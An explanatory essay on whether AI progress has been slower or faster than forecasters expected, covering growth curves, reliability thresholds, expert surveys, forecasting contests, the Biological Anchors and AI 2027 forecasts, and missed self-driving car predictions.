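# Whether AI progress has been slower than practitioners expected, and whether it is steady or accelerates past a threshold

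## What was expected, and what a threshold means

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have a poor record, with some too early and others too late. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years, as Krisher (2016) reported in *Exec*. Five years later, most Lyft rides still had human drivers. In September 2026 Alphabet's driverless service, Waymo, was open in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey, conducted a few months before Zimmer's prediction, that asked machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones. Their answers put mathematics fit for a journal decades away, but machines were already producing publishable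 proofs by September 2026.

These two cases can't simply be averaged to determine whether AI has been slower than practitioners expected, because the forecasts concern different things. Zimmer forecast a share of rides, while Grace and colleagues asked when a task would become feasible for AI, whether or not anyone then used AI to do it.

### Capability, use and economic effect

"AI progress" can mean a change in capability, which is what a system can do when tested. It can also mean a change in how widely firms and households use the technology, whose spread economists call diffusion. Or it can mean economic effect, the resulting change in output, revenue, prices or jobs. A forecast can predict one of these too early and another too late.

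Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, describes how capability, use and revenue developed at different times in digital music. MP3 compression solved the technical problem by making songs small enough to send over a network. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that the public wanted digital music. But licences, payment systems and the record labels' incentives had not yet adapted. The industry's revenue fell, and streaming took about two decades to turn the technology into a working business. A prediction at the time of Napster that digital music was about to take over would have been right about capability and use but wrong about revenue for years.

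The same column gives a smaller example from AI. VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but a coloured overlay convinced them of the product's value, because they could show it to patients who might otherwise leave without treatment. A test of how well the software reads X-rays would not have shown this.

Most of the recent evidence on capability concerns language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using large amounts of data, until its output improves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps without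 a person directing each one.

### Four shapes of growth

"Steady" progress can mean adding the same amount every year or doubling every year. Each row of this table starts at 1.

| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| S-shaped | nearly doubles at first, then slows towards a ceiling of 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
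| Superexponential | doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 2,097,152 |

The S-shaped row stays close to the exponential row for the first two years, so early data are seldom enough to tell whether growth will level off. In the superexponential row, the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. The exponential row is y = 2^t, where t is the year, so log₂ y = t and the plotted heights are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which form a straight line. More generally, a quantity that starts at a and doubles every d years follows log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. The superexponential row has heights of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21 and curves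 upward, while the linear row flattens.

The best-known straight line of this kind in AI tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every 207 days, or grown roughly 3.4-fold a year.

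Exponential growth has no take-off point. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier doublings combined, so on a linear axis the curve looks flat and then steep near the end of the chart, whatever date the chart ends on. The apparent bend is not evidence that anything changed at that point.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the unit of measurement. Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that usefulness grows with the logarithm of technology. If Claasen was right, memory chips that double in capacity at regular intervals give their users the same modest improvement each time, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in usefulness.

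### Three kinds of threshold

A real turning point needs a mechanism, and people use the word "threshold" for several quite different ones.

A performance threshold is the level of quality or reliability a system must reach before it is of much use for a task. For example, a taxi that drives itself but needs a person ready to take over doesn't save the cost of a driver. An adoption threshold, also called a tipping point or critical mass, is the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour or product before the rest follow without further pushing. A feedback threshold is the point at which progress speeds up further progress enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of new advances. In AI, the usual candidate is the point at which AI systems do enough of the research needed to build better AI systems.

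These thresholds would show up differently in the data. When a system crosses a performance threshold, use can jump while capability keeps growing at the same pace. At an adoption threshold, use can jump even if the product hasn't improved at all. Only the feedback threshold changes how fast capability grows, and on a logarithmic axis the line would start to bend upward. A sudden increase in customers is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

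The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 thought runaway feedback was possible but unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### How smooth improvement can look sudden

Simple arithmetic explains many performance thresholds. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes the task with probability p^100, which is 0.6% when p is 95%, 37% when p is 99%, and 90% when p is 99.9%. Someone who counts only finished tasks will see the agent go from almost always failing to usually succeeding after a gain of less than five percentage points in reliability per step.

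*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the number of steps, H, at which the success rate on a task falls to a given level s. If p is the accuracy on each step, H = ln(s)/ln(p). With a 50% chance of success, an agent with 90% step accuracy can complete a task of between 6 and 7 steps, one with 99% can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete 693. The first improvement is nine percentage points and the second is nine-tenths of a point, yet each makes the feasible task about ten times longer. For the horizon to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99%. These shrinking gains can look like progress running out on a benchmark of single steps, even though the horizon is still doubling.

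Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, the task length it can handle at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50%. At 99% it is a seventieth, and at 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. With the horizon doubling every seven months, agents would reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after they reach it at 50%. A forecaster who sees an agent do a job half the time and expects firms to rely on it next year could therefore be years too early, even if capability stays on trend.

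The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as a task went on, even when it needed no planning or outside knowledge. They supplied a dictionary that gave each word a number, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy declined partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of past turns, later accuracy dropped further.

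Reasoning models did not have this weakness. The language model DeepSeek-V3, without writing out its reasoning, could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. This jump came from a change of method, so compounding is only one possible cause of jumps.

METR's own figures also depart from the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate. The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, whereas a constant rate predicts about three times. Ord dropped this assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data and the risk of failure seemed to fall as a task went on. A falling risk would make very long tasks more feasible than the half-life model implies, and near-perfect reliability harder to reach. Two curves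 that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

Even the falling risk may be a result of averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half of a set of tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Its average success rate is 63% if the tasks have 10 steps and 18% if they have 100. A single per-step success rate that gave 63% at 10 steps would give only about 1% at 100. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable per step as tasks get longer, even though its reliability is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proved more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that the usual kind of success curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays level or rises within each task.

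Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In METR's first data release, Zhao's test on such runs gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These results don't change the basic point that something with many necessary parts improves late and then fast. It is unclear how late that improvement comes at the 99% reliability that much paid work requires.

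### Amara's law and Dornbusch's remark

Amara's law is popular with people who have watched a forecast fail. It holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, and the first written instance of his remark is unknown. The best evidence of its origin is a note by Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Ridley printed the note below a newspaper column in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo wrote that Amara had voiced the idea long before the two met, and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Amara regarded it as an observation more than a law.

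The claim that progress was first slower and then faster than expected is about forecasters, and it can be true without a threshold. Suppose someone expects a quantity that starts at 1 to gain 5 every year, but it doubles every year instead. The forecast for year 3 is 16 and the outcome is 8. The forecast for year 5 is 26 and the outcome is 32. The forecast is too high and then too low, even though the growth rate stays the same.

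Digitopoly's explanation is economic. Early on, enthusiasts overlook procurement rules, compatibility checks, staff training and habit. Later they miss how thousands of firms, adjusting to one another, build things that nobody designed, as happened with the commercial internet between 1995 and 2025. Ridley adds a rule of thumb that expectations turn out about right after some 15 years. Ridley also predicts that self-driving cars will disappoint for a decade, then "suddenly start popping up everywhere" at the end of the next. The supporting cases are steam locomotives, electricity, the internet and genomics, all technologies that succeeded or that Ridley thought were about to. A technology that kept disappointing would count against the second half of the law, and a list of successes can't show how many such technologies there have been.

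Rudiger Dornbusch, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that a currency crisis like Mexico's is slower to arrive than people expect and quicker once it starts: "It took forever and then it took a night." The remark comes from an undated Frontline interview, *dr. rudi dornbusch*, given while Ernesto Zedillo was president of Mexico (1994–2000). The previous president, Carlos Salinas, had held the peso high against the dollar to bring inflation down. Imports became cheap and the trade deficit grew. In 1994 Mexico moved its debt into short-term loans tied to the dollar, and then the peso collapsed.

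People now apply the remark to events in general, but unlike Amara's law, it originally described a system with a breaking point. Strain built up in Mexico for years while investors stayed for the high returns. Once they lost confidence, the government's short-term debt left it no time to recover. This resembles an adoption threshold in reverse, because each investor who left gave the others more reason to leave. In 1993 Dornbusch had shown Salinas that Mexico was following the path Chile took before its crash, but he did not think such a warning was enough, because an investor also needs to know when the crash will come.

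## Surveys and forecasts checked against outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using nearly identical questions. The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

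| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI (all tasks) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but people who had published at the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year shift. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

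Older polls give no sign that typical researchers once expected HLMI soon and were disappointed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies, with a median date of 2040. That is earlier than the 2016 answer, but their definition was easier to meet because a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. They also published votes from a 2006 conference, where 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% thought they never would.

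In a late 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the respondents' combined forecast for HLMI was 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### Two questions, seventy years apart

Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. But in 2023 the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the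 last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two sets of answers should agree, but in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

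Answers to the two wordings differ by more than the 13-year shift, so 2047 is a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. The shift is more credible, because both surveys used the same mix of wordings. Even the wording that gave the later date in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined answer in 2022.

The surveys also contain a little evidence about acceleration. In 2016, 67% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% thought the first half was faster. In 2023 the shares were 60% and 17%. But people who judge progress by absolute gains would also say the second half was faster if progress had simply doubled at a steady rate. In 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more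 than ten times faster in under five years.

### Milestones that came early and late

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the predicted dates for many of the narrower milestones have passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with events up to 2023. In the table below, the 2016 dates come from Grace and colleagues, rounded to the nearest year. The 2022 dates and all the outcomes except the one for mathematics come from Alexander.

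| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, seeing only the screen | 2022 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
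| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2037 | 2026 |

Alexander found that the 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. That count depends on some uncertain judgements. For example, one of Alexander's tables lists transcribing speech as well as a person as achieved, while another lists it as unachieved. The method of averaging also matters. The 2016 respondents' median date for AI beating an expert at simple factual questions was 2021, while Grace and colleagues' fitted curves gave 2023. AI did this in 2022, a year late by the median and a year early by the fitted curves.

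The 2022 respondents did much worse. All nine milestones that AI had reached by the time Alexander wrote came sooner than they forecast, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. AI had reached some of the nine before the survey began. For example, a program called Pluribus beat poker champions in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones within four months of the survey's close, although respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

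Experts' forecasts got worse between 2016 and 2022, despite six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that many experts gave a number of years that merely sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. Someone who always answers "six years" for a moderately hard problem will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. The median milestone date did become three years later over those six years. Grace and colleagues found the same drift when they compared 18 milestones, 15 of which had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016. Taken at face value, the later dates mean that researchers in 2022 thought progress on specific tasks had been slower than they once expected, but events within months showed that they had moved their forecasts too far back.

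The 2016 respondents' largest error was in mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, in 2050 and to produce publishable research in 2059. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software confirmed. The research milestone also requires AI to do such work routinely and to choose the theorems it proves, so a strict judge might consider it only partly met. Even so, the forecast was about three decades too late for most of what it described.

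The 2023 survey added the harder task of solving one problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. Respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, or around the middle of the century. They expected a similar wait between the novel and publishable theorems, but they seem to have had the order of those two wrong. The 2026 proofs appeared while Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, was still describing AI agents' writing as poor.

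The late milestones include folding laundry and several games. In 2022 respondents expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it reached any other milestone on the list, but it still hadn't a year later. The scoring may explain some of this lateness. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, which in the later surveys meant that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander instead recorded whether anyone had done it. No large company needs an AI that wins at Angry Birds, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the task was beyond AI. The delay in folding laundry is stronger evidence, because a robot that folds clothes quickly would have buyers.

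Across the whole list of tasks, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master them and the order in which it did. A respondent could therefore be roughly right about the average speed of AI progress but badly wrong about any particular task.

### Contests and panels

Professional and amateur forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest to predict benchmark scores. The forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%.

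In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists in AI and other risks made forecasts alongside superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. Both groups predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The specialists said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google system won gold in July 2025, so the specialists were off by about five years and the superforecasters by about ten, which means the superforecasters' skill on geopolitical questions did not carry over to this one.

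Forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the outcomes. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the organisers. In the table, o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
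| SWE-bench Verified (real faults in Python software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office chores on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
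| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts look more accurate when judged by final scores than by gains. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters who started from o3's score expected a further gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. On Cybench they expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Some had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

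Forecasters made their largest error on revenue, partly because the question gave them a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. These well-informed enthusiasts overestimated public concern and underestimated sales, even though 2025 was one of the years in which capability supposedly outran usefulness.

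The respondents were enthusiasts, recruited by AI Digest mainly through its newsletter and X. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, most of them five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores evidently can't settle a disagreement about the next ten years.

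Cotra came third in this survey and scored the entry on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. Forecasters are usually accused of the opposite, underrating test scores and overrating real-world use.

For 2026 Cotra made ten further predictions, two each in five areas. One in each pair was a task that AI would probably manage by December, with about an 80% chance, and the other was a task it probably wouldn't, with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has the results as of 13 August:

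| Area | Likely by December (80%) | Unlikely by December (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done, with several perfect scores | Write a publishable paper from scratch: ambiguous, as the proofs existed but the writing was weak |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2: not done |
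| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. This figure is an impression, and Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models. The differences between areas are probably more reliable. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, while progress in logistics, which requires an agent to deal with caterers and guests over several weeks, was roughly on schedule. Cotra also pointed out that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so a list of checkable milestones will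 overstate general progress.

Cotra's forecast for the time horizon became outdated even sooner. In January 2026, the longest horizon at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already seemed too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. By comparison, AI Impacts estimated that its 2023 survey took 16 minutes.

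The panel has still underestimated progress on benchmarks. In one round, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that round closed. The test's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower.

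*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records a similar case. When the forecasting round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

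Those forecasts were in effect a reasonable extension of METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every 207 days. On that trend, 1.5 hours on 20 April becomes 3.5 hours on 31 December, but actual progress was faster. The experts expected progress to slow in later years. The same trend reaches eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert forecast was 2030 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2028.

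The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

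News coverage widely repeated a different number from this panel. Panellists were asked what share of the panel would later pick "rapid" progress by 2030 as the scenario closest to reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The answers can't be read as probabilities, because someone certain of rapid progress might still expect half the panel to deny it. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

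### Why "Biological Anchors" gave a late date

Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Biological Anchors", tried to calculate when human-level AI would arrive, based on the computing power needed to train it. Its central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains what went wrong with the forecast.

The method starts with a guess at how much calculation it would take to train a human-level system. The guesses, called anchors, came from biology. One was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on all the calculation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution, around 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Cotra weighted the anchors and then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing. This is the amount of calculation in the largest training run, multiplied by how efficiently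 the software uses it. Software that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute without new hardware.

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes log R / log g years to grow by a factor of R. For a target of 10^12 times the 2020 level, the wait is about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, the rate Cotra's figures implied, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, the actual rate in the years to 2025. This calculation omits most of the detail in Cotra's report, but it shows why the growth rate mattered more than the strange-looking anchors that drew most of the criticism. Making the target ten times larger adds only one year to the wait at the faster rate and less than two at the slower.

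Most of the error came from software. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from hardware, mainly because Cotra's model had no term for longer training runs. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

The software estimate was based mainly on one paper about image-classification programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a landmark program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than on general ability. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where the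 easy savings remain, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written in the report that this was the least studied of the four main inputs.

When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date is still untested, but the model's assumed growth rates have proved wrong so far. This undermines the 2020 report's estimate of a less than 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had warned that using fixed values for uncertain growth rates would make the model overconfident.

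### How AI 2027 graded itself

The clearest case of AI progress falling short of practitioners' expectations involves a forecast of very fast progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which it compared its predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule.

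The 65% combines very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October. The scenario had the leading company there in June.
- The time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's own model. The published graph had contained an error, and against the line it displayed the pace was 0.66.
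- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start of 2025.

Some of the shortfall therefore reflects a corrected starting point or a faulty graph rather than slower progress during the year. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because it regards growth in computing power as less informative than growth in capability, which is reasonable, but it made that choice after the results were in.

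In the scenario, takeoff begins with automated programming about 21 months after publication and ends with superintelligence at about 32 months. If progress continues at 65% of that pace, takeoff would begin at about 32 months and end at about 49, which is from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved takeoff to the period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

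The forecasters had also moved their own dates later over 2025. By early 2026, the median date for fully automated programming was 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and the early 2030s for Eli Lifland, his co-author on the scenario. In February 2026, AI could fairly be said to be behind the expectations of its most bullish forecasters, although it was ahead of the expert panel's. The group moved its dates earlier again in November 2026.

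### Who answers, and which questions get asked

"Practitioners" covers people with very different views. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047 among conference authors surveyed in 2023 and 2030 among the AI Digest's volunteers. Progress could be slower than the volunteers expected but faster than the conference authors expected, so whether AI has been slower than expected depends on whose expectations are meant. The largest surveys may also miss some of the people closest to the work. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Such differences probably had little effect on the average date, because most of the background traits they checked had no clear link to when people expected HLMI.

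Forecasting questions tend to favour tasks that are easier to train AI systems to do, because forecasts can only be scored on measurable outcomes and measurable tasks are easier to train for. Companies work hard to improve their scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, because customers and rivals watch them. No equivalent score exists for organising a wedding or running a department, so forecasts are seldom checked on the tasks where AI progress may be slowest.

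The AI Digest survey, Cotra's review and the grading of AI 2027 also overlap. All three cover 2025 and rely on SWE-bench Verified and on the revenue of OpenAI, alone or combined with that of its rivals. Cotra entered the survey that supplied the questions for the review, and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of that survey. The agreement among the three sources that coding scores fell short of forecasts and revenue didn't is therefore closer to one observation than to three. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because a forecaster's reliability only becomes clear over many independent questions. None of the forecasts of long-range dates, which matter most to anyone making plans, has resolved yet.

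## Self-driving cars and radiology

Survey respondents mostly forecast what AI would be able to do, whereas executives working on self-driving cars forecast when products would arrive. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

Some of the predicted dates had already slipped once. Google co-founder Sergey Brin promised in 2012 that self-driving cars would be available to everyone in five years. In 2015 Google said its finished product was five years away, according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*.

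The table below adds five predictions to Lyft's. The first and last come from Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*, the second from Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, Ford's from Meyer's *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (2017), and General Motors' from a TechYes retrospective.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
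|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York in 2017 | Did not happen |
| Ford, January 2017 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | A new chief executive put the plan under review seven months later |
| General Motors, 2018 | Mass production of cars with no steering wheel or pedals by 2019 | Did not happen; the company closed its driverless unit in 2024 |
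| Elon Musk, 2019 | Buying any car but a fully self-driving Tesla is "financially insane" | Owners still had to supervise their cars in autumn 2026 |

The goal has narrowed since then. Brooks, a roboticist, points out that "self-driving car" once included a family car that would take its owner anywhere. The term now usually means a taxi that works within a set area and can get help from remote staff.

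Several companies gave up before reaching even that. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 (Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

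### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo leads the American market. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities and providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

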